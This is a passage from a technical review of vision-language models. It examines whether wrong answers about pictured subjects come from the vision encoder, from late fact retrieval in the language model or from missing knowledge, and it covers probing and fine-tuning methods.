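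They illustrate the left-hand column with two examples, the Marktkirche church and the Timken Museum of Art. Given the names, the language model answers that the church's altar was spared in the Second World War and that the museum has five galleries. Given photographs, the VLM is still right about the war but answers that the museum has one gallery. In their account, the encoder recognises the church but not the museum.

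Even in the top left cell, the connection between picture and name can be missing, as it was for many ImageNet classes in LLaVA. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) studies this case by taking concepts that the encoder and the language model have each learned and removing them from the VLM's training data.

### The rank of the correct name

Developers often don't publish what their encoders were trained on, so Liang and colleagues measured recognition from the outside. As in CLIP's zero-shot classification, they compared each photograph with the names of all candidate subjects, and then sorted the names by similarity. The position of the correct name is its rank, and the average over all m photographs of a subject e is Rank_e:

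Rank_e = (rank for photograph 1 + … + rank for photograph m) / m

Suppose there are two photographs of the Alder museum and four candidate names. The first photograph has a similarity of 0.24 with "Birch museum", 0.22 with "town library", 0.21 with "Alder museum" and 0.15 with "railway station", so the correct name ranks third. The correct name ranks first for the second photograph. Rank_e is the average of the two ranks, (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. A perfect encoder would score 1.

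Real lists are much longer. Encyclopedic-VQA, the dataset in this study, covers up to 16,700 kinds of subject. In a list that long, the synagogue's rank of 516 would be in the top 3.1%, but 515 wrong names would still rank above the correct one.

### Nine pairs of encoder and language model

Liang and colleagues trained nine VLMs, one for each pairing of three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DFN) with three language models (Vicuna, Llama 3.1 and Qwen-2.5). For each VLM, they kept only the questions that it answered correctly when the words "This is [name]" replaced the photograph, so its errors when shown the photograph can't come from missing facts. They also dropped questions that it answered correctly without either the photograph or the name.

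With CLIP as the encoder, the researchers compared subjects ranked under 500 with those ranked over 3,000. Accuracy on the second group was 87% lower for Vicuna, 100% lower for Llama 3.1 and only 21% lower for Qwen-2.5. These drops are relative, so an 87% drop would take an accuracy of 50% down to 6.5%. With SigLIP, all three language models lost about half their accuracy between the best-known and the least-known subjects. With DFN, the loss reached 100%.

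Vicuna's accuracy with CLIP held up until the rank reached about 3,000 and then fell sharply. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a threshold below which the encoder recognises a subject well enough. If so, the synagogue, with a rank of 516, should cause little trouble. Rank seems to predict average accuracy better than it explains individual errors.

Qwen-2.5's small drop is some evidence against the view that the encoder sets the limit, since Qwen-2.5 and Vicuna used the same CLIP encoder. But each language model had its own set of questions, so the two drops are not strictly comparable.

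### Fine-tuning with a frozen encoder

Liang and colleagues tested whether training the language model could make up for an encoder that doesn't know the subject. They froze the vision encoder and fine-tuned only the language model, on either of two kinds of data. In the naming data, the question was what the photograph showed and the answer was the subject's name. The factual data kept the original questions. The test questions covered the same subjects as the training questions but were different.

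Factual data improved all nine models, by 4.6 percentage points on average, while naming data made almost no difference. But neither helped the CLIP-based models with the least-known subjects. For subjects ranked over 3,000, naming data did not improve Vicuna or Llama 3.1 and made Qwen-2.5 worse, while factual data lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 and Qwen-2.5 by about a third.

This pattern is what one would expect if the image vectors lacked the necessary distinctions.

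However, the evidence is thin. Each training set covered only 90 to 123 subjects, with about 20 questions per subject. For CLIP, the researchers sampled ten subjects from each band of ranks, and the last band began just above 1,024, so the results for ranks over 3,000 may rest on about ten subjects. According to the researchers, these runs also left the projector unchanged, so they did not test the remedy that had worked for LLaVA on ImageNet.

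### Training the encoder first

The researchers' own method, VisPRE, has two stages. The first trains the vision encoder and its text encoder on pairs of photographs and names, using the same method as CLIP's original training. The second puts the improved vision encoder into the VLM and trains the whole model on the factual questions. The averages below are calculated from the published results for the nine models.

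| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 44.5% |
| Naming data, encoder frozen | 44.7% |
| Factual data, encoder frozen | 49.1% |
| Factual data, encoder also trained | 50.4% |
| Both kinds of data, encoder also trained | 50.0% |
| VisPRE | 51.3% |

VisPRE gave the best result in six of the nine models, with gains of 2.4 to 10.4 points over no fine-tuning. But about two-thirds of the average gain did not require unfreezing the encoder. VisPRE's lead over ordinary fine-tuning on both kinds of data was only 1.3 points. In a single model, a lead of that size could easily be due to chance, because an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points with 531 to 717 test questions.

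The method should matter most for poorly recognised subjects, and the results are more favourable for them. With CLIP, VisPRE improved all three models at every level of rank, especially on the least-known subjects, where fine-tuning with a frozen encoder had failed. The synagogue's rank improved from 516 to 10, and the VLM now answered correctly that the synagogue's books went to Israel.

Some of the other published examples are less convincing. When asked in what century Upper Canada Village is set, the original model answered "1800" and the VisPRE model answered "19th", which may be a difference in format more than in recognition. All the test subjects had also appeared in training, so VisPRE taught the encoder about particular subjects, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would help with others.

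### An unknown name or an unfamiliar appearance

A poor rank can mean that the vision encoder doesn't distinguish the subject from others. It can also mean that the text encoder never learned the name, as happened with the scientific names of birds that OpenCLIP recognised easily by their common names. The second problem would not affect a VLM, which doesn't use the text encoder.

Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) show in *BioCLIP 2* how much the name can matter. They tested the version of CLIP that LLaVA uses on ten biological tasks, first with class names alone and then with five labelled images per class.

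| Task | Guessing | CLIP, names only | CLIP, five labelled images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton | 1.2% | 1.3% | 48.2% |
| Insects | 1.0% | 9.0% | 50.6% |
| North American birds | 0.2% | 66.5% | 68.2% |
| Average of ten tasks | 2.2% | 25.5% | 58.3% |

CLIP's image vectors separate plankton classes well enough that five examples of each class are sufficient to identify nearly half of the test images, even though CLIP cannot identify plankton from class names alone. A measure like Rank_e would not have detected this separation.

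A similar test with labelled photographs of the least-known buildings would show which explanation applies to them. The synagogue's better rank doesn't settle the question, because VisPRE's first stage also trained the text encoder. The better answers are stronger evidence, because the text encoder isn't part of the VLM, so they must come from the changed vision encoder or from the fine-tuning that followed.

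### When a probe finds nothing

A test with labelled examples can also miss information that is in the encoder's vectors, if there are too few examples or the readout is too simple. In October 2026, researchers showed VLMs computer-rendered objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks, each from two sides, and asked for the number of blocks of every colour. Qwen3.5-27B got every count right for 3.0% of the objects. Simple probes on the averaged vectors of several vision encoders managed at most 3.5%, so the counts seemed to be missing from the vectors too.

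Those probes had learned from only about 80 objects at a time. The researchers then trained a probe that could attend to individual image patches instead of averaging them. It recovered all the counts from the Qwen vision encoder's vectors for 14.7% of the test objects after training on 200 objects, 42.0% after 400 and 61.7% after 800. Its accuracy was still rising. Fine-tuning the language model on the same 800 objects, with the encoder frozen, raised the VLM's own accuracy to 68.6%.

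The researchers caution that low scores from small training sets do not prove that information is absent, and that averaging the vectors can hide information that individual patches contain. The same caution applies to the failed fine-tuning runs on rare subjects, because they are also a kind of readout. Twenty questions about each building may have been too few for the language model to learn which features of the image vectors identify that building.

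### What a language model can make up for

Language models can sometimes compensate for weak image vectors. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, tested this on several LLaVA-type models with CLIP encoders. They used 567 photographs of animals and people, in which annotations marked 2,840 body parts, such as a cat's ear. With the logit lens, they checked how highly the correct word ranked at the image patches that showed each part, and converted its position into a score:

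score = 1 − ln(position) / ln(vocabulary size)

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a token ranked first scores 1 and a token ranked eighth scores 1 − 2.08/10.37 ≈ 0.80. The intact models averaged about 0.8 or more.

An ear is hard to recognise without the rest of the cat. Takishita and colleagues therefore blocked attention between the patches of each part and the rest of the photograph, and compared the effects:

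- **Blocked in the language model only.** Scores fell slightly, so the encoder had normally already combined the ear with its surroundings.
- **Blocked in both.** Scores collapsed.
- **Blocked in the vision encoder only.** Scores largely recovered inside the language model. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA they came close to those of the intact model, while smaller models recovered less.

The language model could fill the gap because the other patches still showed the cat, and it had already learned what cats' ears are. A museum the encoder has never seen is a harder case. The encoder may still detect its arches, columns and windows, and a language model could learn to identify the museum from that combination, but it would need training examples.

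Compensation of this kind might explain why Qwen-2.5 lost so much less accuracy than Vicuna on poorly ranked subjects. Ghosh and colleagues also found that a better language model improved naming with the same CLIP encoder. But body parts of familiar animals are very different from obscure buildings, so this explanation remains a guess.

### How often the encoder saw the subject

Whether an encoder learns to recognise a subject depends heavily on how often the subject appears in its training data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured this for 4,029 concepts in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. For each concept, they counted the image-text pairs in large datasets where the caption mentioned the concept and a tagging model found it in the image. They then compared the counts with the accuracy of CLIP models trained on those datasets.

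| Matching pairs in the training data | Small CLIP model, 12 million pairs | Large CLIP model, 400 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5% | 60.4% |
| 1–10 | 25.6% | 58.9% |
| 10–100 | 32.1% | 62.4% |
| 100–1,000 | 45.7% | 67.6% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 57.1% | 76.7% |

Accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(count)

From the second row to the last, the count grows about a thousandfold and the small model's accuracy rises by 31.5 points, so b is about 10.5 points per tenfold increase. For the large model, b is about 6 points. If a building appears 50 times in the small dataset, another 450 pictures should add about 10 points, but the next 10 points would take 4,500 more.

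The 60.4% accuracy for concepts with a count of zero looks surprising. Udandarao and colleagues note that their searches miss some occurrences, so a zero doesn't prove that the model never saw the concept. Like Rank_e, the accuracy figures also depend on the concepts' names, and may partly reflect how well the text encoder learned those words.

The trend held when the researchers removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a training set of 200 million. Experiments that deliberately change the data provide more direct evidence. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) reports that including rare concepts more often in a CLIP-type model's pretraining raised its accuracy on them. The model beat a standard one on rare concepts after training on half as many samples, with negligible loss on common concepts.

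Newer encoders are also better at rare subjects. Udandarao and colleagues collected photographs of 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. CLIP's accuracy was 75.5% on ImageNet and 45.3% on these concepts, a gap of 30 points. The gap was about 16 points for the kind of SigLIP encoder that Liang and colleagues used, and about 12 points for the kind of DFN encoder they used.

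Recognition also depends on what else is in the picture. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how often pairs of words appeared together in captions, relative to what their separate frequencies would predict. They generated 200,000 images, each combining an ImageNet object with something else. CLIP's accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of images with the most usual pairings than for the 5% with the least usual. Pasting a small picture of an unlikely object into a real photograph lowered accuracy by up to 10 points.

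The same correlation appeared in LLaVA's answers to questions about images. An encoder that has learned to recognise a museum can therefore still fail to recognise it in an unusual setting. Training on the edited photographs nearly removed the effect for other photographs edited in the same way, but barely changed it for the generated images.

### Encoders trained on new data

The clearest test of what new data can do comes from biology. Gu and colleagues collected 214 million images of 952,257 kinds of organism and trained BioCLIP 2 on them, starting from the weights of the CLIP model in the plankton test above. With names alone, average accuracy rose from 25.5% to 55.6% across the ten tasks and from 7.6% to 83.8% on fungi.

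Part of this gain comes from learning names. But the test with five labelled images per class depends only on the image vectors, and BioCLIP 2 still averaged 78.3% on it, compared with 58.3% for CLIP. On insects, BioCLIP 2 scored 89.3% and CLIP 50.6%. Training on the new data therefore also improved the image vectors, which now captured differences between species that CLIP's vectors missed or captured less clearly.

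Training on the same very large biological dataset barely helped with plankton. BioCLIP 2 scored 3.9% with names and 50.5% with five labelled images, only slightly more than CLIP. The models in *Planktonzilla* (2026), trained on 17 million plankton images, did much better than BioCLIP 2 at every level from kingdom to species.

Its successor, BioCLIP 2.5 Huge, is 5.7% better at classifying species, according to Imageomics' *Vision Foundation Models for the Tree of Life*. But it is also larger, and its training set grew only from 214 million to 233 million images, so the extra data probably explains little of the improvement.

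General VLMs fall further behind such a specialist as the categories become finer. Rayeed and colleagues found that the best of their 18 VLMs identified an organism's class (a broad group such as birds or insects) in 73.1% of the photographs, compared with 87.4% for BioCLIP 2. For scientific names, BioCLIP 2 was right twice as often. But BioCLIP 2 is a dual-encoder model, so it would need a trained connection to a language model to answer questions about a species in words.

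A specialist encoder may need no further training if the task is only identification. *ShellfishNet* (2026) compares 23 fine-tuned models on photographs of marine molluscs, and the best model averaged 84.4%. BioCLIP 2, frozen and given only scientific names, reached 88.0%. Some of the test photographs may have been in BioCLIP 2's training data, since both collections draw on the same public sources, and nobody outside the project can check for overlap image by image.

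## What if the missing piece is a fact about the subject?

A VLM whose encoder recognises the museum can still give the wrong number of galleries. The language model may have learned the number from text but fail to retrieve it when given a photograph. Or it may never have learned the number, which Liang and colleagues describe as missing textual knowledge. To distinguish these cases, researchers ask the question again with the museum's name in place of the photograph, as in the ImageWikiQA test of LLaVA.

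### The same question with a name or a picture

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, collected pictures of 15,395 celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos. They asked each VLM to name the subjects and dropped every picture it got wrong. Then they asked factual questions about the remaining subjects, either by giving the name, as in a question about Robin Williams's spouse, or by showing the picture and asking about "the subject of this image".

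| Model | Subjects named correctly | Accuracy with name | Accuracy with picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 45.3% | 27.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, CLIP encoder | 844 | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, SigLIP encoder | 660 | 37.7% | 20.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 65.6% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6% | 43.3% |

Each model had its own set of subjects, so only the two accuracies within a row are comparable. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 39% lower with pictures than with names, although it could name every subject shown. When a question asked for a person's spouse or parent, a common mistake was to name the person in the picture. Pictures occasionally helped, for instance when a French national team shirt revealed an athlete's language.

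Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, found a larger gap in seven VLMs. They kept a question only if the model could name the object, answered correctly when given both the picture and the name, and could not guess the answer from a meaningless picture such as random pixels. The models answered 84.70% of these questions correctly when given the name and a meaningless picture, but only 42.05% when given the real picture without the name. The filter widens the gap somewhat, because it kept only questions the models had already answered correctly with the name present.

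The gap also appears in arithmetic, not just in questions about facts. Ashok and colleagues tested models on sums such as a handwritten digit plus 17. Accuracy was 98.66% when the question stated the digit and 31.28% when only the picture showed it, even though the models could read the digits. Part of the problem therefore seems to be that models struggle to use anything they recognise in a picture for a further step.

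*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar et al., 2025) compared 14 VLMs with the original versions of their language models, again using only subjects that the VLM could name. Eleven VLMs did worse with the picture than the language model did with the name. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 28% against its language model's 44%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had far more training on images, scored 28% against 30%. Training on images had changed the language models inside the LLaVA systems, so forgotten facts could explain some of the gap for those systems. Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same VLM both versions of each question.

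### Identifying the subject too late

Venhoff and colleagues explain the gap by the order in which a language model does its work. Suppose a question asks which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in. A text-only language model handles it roughly as follows:

1. In the early layers, the MLPs at the positions of the name add facts about the glacier to the vectors there, including its link to Argentina.
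2. In the middle and late layers, attention carries the fact that the question asks for to the last position, where the model produces its answer.

Given a photograph, LLaVA-type models start from image vectors that don't resemble the vectors of the name. The glacier's identity becomes clear only in the middle layers, after the MLPs that would have looked up the facts, and the computation can't return to them because each position passes through every layer only once. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) had already proposed this explanation for text-only models' failures on two-step questions.

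Venhoff and colleagues added noise to the vectors of the name or the picture and estimated how much each layer contributed to the resulting change in the answer. In the text-only models, the early layers mattered at the name's positions and the middle-to-late layers at the last position. In three LLaVA-type models, only the middle-to-late layers mattered. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lose little or no accuracy with pictures, used both sets of layers. Linear probes at the question's positions could identify the subject at every layer of these two models but did poorly in the early layers of the LLaVA-type models.

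Cohen and colleagues found similar timing by swapping image vectors. While a LLaVA-type model was naming the subject of a picture, they replaced the vectors at one layer's image positions with those from a picture of another subject. Swaps up to the middle layers usually made the model name the second subject, and swaps in the last layers had no effect. The change came at layer 17, 20 or 24 of 32, depending on the model. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, likewise found that PaliGemma-3B attends most to the picture near the end of its 18 layers. But they tested it on counting objects, so their result shows only when the model uses the picture, not how it retrieves facts.

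Evidence that lateness causes the errors is weaker. Venhoff and colleagues took the outputs of the language model's early MLPs as it processed the name and copied them into the VLM's early layers as it processed the picture. On questions that the language model had answered correctly and the VLM had not, the copied outputs corrected 35% of the VLM's answers, compared with 16% when the researchers inserted them at random positions. Part of that advantage may arise because they searched for the position where the insertion would most favour the language model's answer.

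A more direct test is back-patching, which copies a VLM's own image vectors from later layers into earlier ones so that the early MLPs can process them. It corrected only 13% of the answers, no more than the random insertions did. But in the smaller models, the copied vectors came from layers 6 to 16, which may have been too early for the subject's identity to be clear.

Cohen and colleagues also report evidence against the simplest version of the explanation. They stopped the image vectors from changing after an early layer and checked which subjects the model could still name. With the vectors fixed from the first layer on, LLaVA-MORE-8B named nearly half of the subjects with the SigLIP encoder and over 30% with CLIP. If late identification caused the gap, subjects that the model could identify early should have shown a smaller one. Their gap was larger, at 18.2 points compared with 15.4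 for late subjects with CLIP, and 18.3 compared with 17.0 with SigLIP.

The models were also more accurate about the early subjects when given the name. As a share of that accuracy, the loss was slightly smaller for early subjects than for late ones (41% against 44% with CLIP, and 44% against 50% with SigLIP). That is still a large loss for subjects whose identity was available from the start. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity may be present at the image positions but reach the question's positions too late. The probe results of Venhoff and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, since their probes measured the question's positions.

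### Naming the subject before answering

If this account is right, a prompt should be able to help. Once the model has written "Perito Moreno Glacier", the name enters the first layer as ordinary text, and the early MLPs can retrieve the facts. Venhoff and colleagues tested this with a prompt that told the models to reason step by step. The questions covered only subjects that each VLM had already named correctly, so recognition was not the obstacle.

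| Model | Name, direct answer | Name, step by step | Picture, direct answer | Picture, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 35% | 19% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 45% | 28% | 37% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 46% | 23% | 28% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 45% | 36% | 48% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 72% | 56% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 35% | 28% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 79% | 73% | 79% |

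Answering step by step raised accuracy across all 14 models by an average of 7.8 points with pictures and 3.9 points with names. About half of the gain with pictures is therefore not specific to pictures. The average gap between names and pictures still fell from 6.6 points to 2.8. The two Pixtral models closed all or nearly all of their gap. LLaVA-MORE-8B gained equally with pictures and names, so its gap stayed at 18 points. LLaVA-1.5-7B did slightly worse with pictures because its replies became less structured.

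Many current models reason before they answer without any special prompt. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the main difficulty for these models is naming the subject correctly. Four of them, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B, answered questions about the subjects of pictures. On average, 76.3% of their wrong answers came from mistaking the subject for something else. When the question gave the name, the models correctly answered 84.9% of the questions they had missed for this reason, so supplying the name would have corrected roughly two-thirds of all the errors.

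Asking a model to describe a picture more fully is unlikely to get it to name the subject. Min and colleagues took questions on which a model had named the subject correctly in only some of eight attempts. They inserted a sentence into a failed line of reasoning, just before the first wrong guess. A general description of the picture raised the success rate by 2.1 points, while a distinctive clue, such as the keys that traditionally identify Saint Peter, raised it by 13.3 points. But another model had picked the clues after being given the correct answer, which an ordinary user wouldn't have.

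Training can make a model look for such clues itself. Min and colleagues rewarded two small Qwen models for correct names and for mentioning useful clues, while keeping the vision encoder frozen. The models' accuracy on factual questions about pictures rose by 2.0 and 1.6 points, although the training included no factual questions. These small gains came from better use of what the models already knew.

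### Facts that a model has but does not state

If a VLM has the name but still answers wrongly, its language model may have learned the fact without expressing it. Text-only studies of language models show that this can happen. *Inside-Out* (2025) finds that language models consistently encode more facts internally than they express in their answers. In extreme cases, a model's internal knowledge of an answer is perfect by the paper's measure, yet the model is unlikely to produce that answer even once in many attempts.

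*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) analyzed 4 million responses from 13 language models and found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts tested but often failed to recall them. The failures were most common for obscure facts and for questions that reverse the usual direction, such as asking which museum has a certain painting instead of which paintings a museum has. Letting the models reason first recovered some of the facts. One wrong answer to a question that names the museum is therefore weak evidence that the fact is missing, and asking again with reasoning or from the other direction is worthwhile.

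### Bringing out a fact or supplying it

The prompt "First name the building, then say how many galleries it has" can elicit the right number only if the language model has learned it. If the prompt also includes a page from the museum's website that gives the number, the language model only has to read it. An answer obtained this way shows that the model can use a document, but not that it had already learned the fact.

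*Where Should a Document Live* (Carraz Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a supplied document helps the text-only model Qwen3-8B answer questions about fictional patient records, research papers, stories, financial reports and technical support notes. The average score was 24.9 without the document and 73.6 with it. For the financial reports, the score rose from 2.9 to 66.8.

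When the question comes with a picture, a retrieval system also has to find a document about the right subject. *Ground Then Rank* (2026) describes systems that first collect articles on several possible subjects and then select a passage. These systems can choose the wrong subject, or the wrong passage about the right subject. Besides supplying the missing fact, retrieval can help identify the subject, because VLMs do this much more accurately when given a list of candidate names.

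### How many facts fit in a soft prompt?

A soft prompt can also supply facts, which training stores in its vectors. The capacity measurements cited here all come from text-only models. The most direct is from *Novel-WD* (Méloux and Cerisara, 2024), which trained prefixes for the frozen model BLOOMZ-7.1B on facts newly added to Wikidata, a public database. Each fact appeared in a single training sentence, such as one stating whom a person had married. The model then had to complete five differently worded sentences about that fact.

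The shortest prefix was one learned position in the first layer, with 8,192 trained numbers. The table shows the share of sentences completed correctly. Without a prefix, the model completed 3% to 6% of them correctly.

| Facts per prefix | 1 position, first layer | 20 positions, first layer | 1 position in each of 30 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.4% | 35.3% | 35.4% |
| 3 | 29.1% | 31.5% | 52.0% |
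| 10 | 15.9% | 24.5% | 47.6% |
| 20 | 12.3% | 19.9% | 40.1% |
| 50 | 7.6% | 11.6% | 27.5% |
| 200 | 5.5% | 6.3% | 10.1% |

Adding positions to the first layer helped up to about 20 positions, and 100 were not significantly better. Adding one position to every layer helped much more. With 50 facts, its 27.5% means about 14 correct, including two or three the model would have got right anyway.

These numbers look small next to the 1,568 tokens of text that Kuratov and colleagues stored in a single vector. They also found that capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 vectors were enough for 7,168 tokens in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. But reproducing a text is easier than using the facts in it. Méloux and Cerisara's prefixes almost always learned a single training sentence nearly perfectly, yet the model completed only about a quarter of the reworded sentences.

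*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. In their test, Kuratov and colleagues had given the model the correct preceding words at each step. When Llama-3.1-8B had to generate the 1,568-token texts by itself, accuracy fell from 99.96% to 40.44%, because an early mistake could cause errors in everything after it. With a training method that requires perfect reproduction, one vector still held an average of 1,438 tokens. However, putting such a vector before multiple-choice questions lowered the model's accuracy, even when the prompt also included the original text. When the model had to write out its answers, its performance collapsed almost completely.

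Different training can make the stored content usable. *Cartridges* (2025) describes a "cartridge", a prefix that holds a body of text. A language model generates many questions and answers about the text, and training adjusts the cartridge until the frozen model responds as it would with the text in its prompt. On difficult tests with long documents, the model did as well with a cartridge as with the full text, while using 38.6 times less memory. According to *Cartridges at Scale* (2026), a cartridge feeds into the model's attention layers and is 10 to 100 times shorter than the text.

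In the comparison by Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues, cartridges averaged 70.6, close to the 73.6 for putting the documents in the prompt. Strong compression preserved most of the information. For patient records averaging 11,700 tokens, accuracy fell only from 81.1% to 77.3% when the cartridge shrank from half the record's length to a hundredth of it, or about 117 positions.

A learned prompt can therefore hold many facts if it reaches every layer and its training includes varied questions about them. The ten-vector soft prompts in most VLM experiments meet neither condition. Even a cartridge usually covers only one document, so a system for a thousand museums would need to identify the museum and load the matching cartridge, which is a form of retrieval.

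### Fine-tuning on new facts

Fine-tuning can put new facts into the weights, but in experiments on text-only models it did so slowly and could cause errors elsewhere. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of training questions whose answers the model did not already know. The model learned these answers significantly more slowly than answers consistent with its existing knowledge. As it learned them, its tendency to give false answers rose in proportion.

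*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews later work on the causes. One finding is that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions the way it learned to answer unfamiliar training examples. If those examples gave confident numbers for unfamiliar museums, the model may give a confident number for any obscure museum. Another is that the words of newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

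The amount that LoRA can store rises with its rank r but is finite, according to *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026). Low ranks can store more per trained parameter, which favours many small LoRA modules over one large one, but the small modules are difficult to combine. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues trained a module for each technical support document and averaged the modules that matched a question. The score fell from 57.4 with one retrieved passage to 23.5 with three. Cartridges, which the researchers placed one after another instead of averaging, stayed at about 71 with ten passages.

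With a single correct document, LoRA averaged 64.5 and full fine-tuning 59.8, both below cartridges. Méloux and Cerisara also found that LoRA did worse than a prefix. It got at most 20.4% of sentences correct, despite having 480 times as many trained parameters. But they used the same training settings for both methods, which may not have suited LoRA.

Keeping the weights frozen does not prevent all side effects. Cartridges lowered scores by 6% on general tests and 13% on coding, while LoRA caused no comparable loss. Full fine-tuning also harmed general performance, but users can leave out a cartridge, like any learned prompt, when they don't need it.

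None of these storage experiments used pictures, so they don't show whether a VLM could retrieve the new facts from a photograph. If a VLM learned how many galleries a museum has from text that names the museum, it could have the same trouble recalling the number from a photograph as it does with facts from pretraining. Training examples that pair the photograph with the fact might avoid this problem, but they would have to teach the fact and its connection to the photograph at the same time.

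## How can one tell whether fine-tuning brought out a capability or taught it?

Suppose a VLM answers 30% of questions about gallery counts correctly before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards. These scores could come from a model that already had the counts or from one that learned them from the training examples. Distinguishing the two requires other evidence, such as the model's internal vectors before training or the course of the training.

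### When a probe learns the task

A trained probe is itself a small model and may have learned the task from its labelled examples, so recovering the answer from the frozen model with a probe does not prove that the capability was latent.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads a language model's vector for a word and decides whether the word is a noun, a verb and so on. A control task replaces the real tags with meaningless ones in two steps:

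1. Give every distinct word a random tag. "Walk" might become an adverb.
2. Relabel the text so that each word carries its random tag wherever it occurs.

The language model can't have learned these tags in pretraining, so the probe has to learn them itself. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

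A small neural network probing vectors from ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. A probe that can memorise a random tag for nearly every word could also have memorised the real tags. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that such a probe could learn that "walk" is a verb without using the word's role in the sentence. Linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks on the real tags and more selective.

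The same test works for images. Suppose a probe predicts a building's architectural style from a vision encoder's vectors. The control task assigns each building a random style and uses it for every photograph of that building. If the probe does equally well on the random styles, it may be identifying individual buildings and using memorised labels. Testing it on buildings outside its training set is a further check, because memorised labels don't help there.

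*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this design. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is to memorise each word's tag and guess for unfamiliar words. A high control score shows that the probe can memorise, but not that it did so on the real task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore treats a result with low selectivity as ambiguous.

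Another option is to measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels using the probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, found that this number stayed stable across ten probe settings, but accuracy did not.

Even a sound probe result doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models can encode linguistic properties that their main task doesn't require. Fine-tuning may then have to teach the model to use the information in its answers, as the shape-matching training on squiggles may have done.

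### A prefix in place of a probe

A learned prompt can replace the separate classifier, so the model itself gives the answer. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tried this with GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters. They trained a prefix for each of five linguistic tasks, and GPT-2 answered with new symbols standing for the possible labels. They also trained two ordinary probes on GPT-2's vectors, one linear and one a small neural network.

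To find out how much each method learns by itself, they repeated the training on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. They also ran a control task with random tags. These are the results for part-of-speech tagging:

| Method | Pretrained GPT-2, real tags | Pretrained GPT-2, random tags | Random weights, real tags | Random weights, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |
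| Neural-network probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |
| Always the most common tag | 12.58% | 6.58% | 12.58% | 6.58% |

When GPT-2 had random weights, the prefix did barely better than always choosing the most common tag, so it seems to learn very little by itself. But on pretrained GPT-2 it scored 74.48% on random tags, which GPT-2 could not have learned in pretraining. The prefix's selectivity of 19.80 points was the lowest of the three methods.

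Li and colleagues explain the contradiction by noting that control accuracy depends on the model's vectors as well as the method. All three methods did worse on random tags when GPT-2 had random weights than when it had pretrained ones. Pretrained vectors probably distinguish words better, which makes it easier to attach any label to them, even a meaningless one.

A learned prompt can therefore depend on what the frozen model learned in pretraining and still teach it something new. If a VLM can tell museums apart, a long prefix might teach it invented gallery counts for them, much as the tagging prefix taught a model invented tags for words. But the tagging prefix had 200 positions and was trained on about 116,000 examples, so a soft prompt of ten vectors trained on a thousand examples would probably teach much less.

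### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues measure how much a model absorbs from its training labels. They start with how surprising each label is to the model just before the model trains on it. If the model gives the correct label a probability of p, the surprise, or loss, is −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit for a probability of ½ and 2 bits for a probability of ¼. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), is

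EDL = sum of the losses before training on each example − number of examples × final test loss

Suppose four training examples have losses of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3 bits, and the trained model has an average loss of 0.25 bits on new examples. Then

EDL = (2.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.3) − 4 × 0.25 = 3.8 − 1.0 = 2.8 bits

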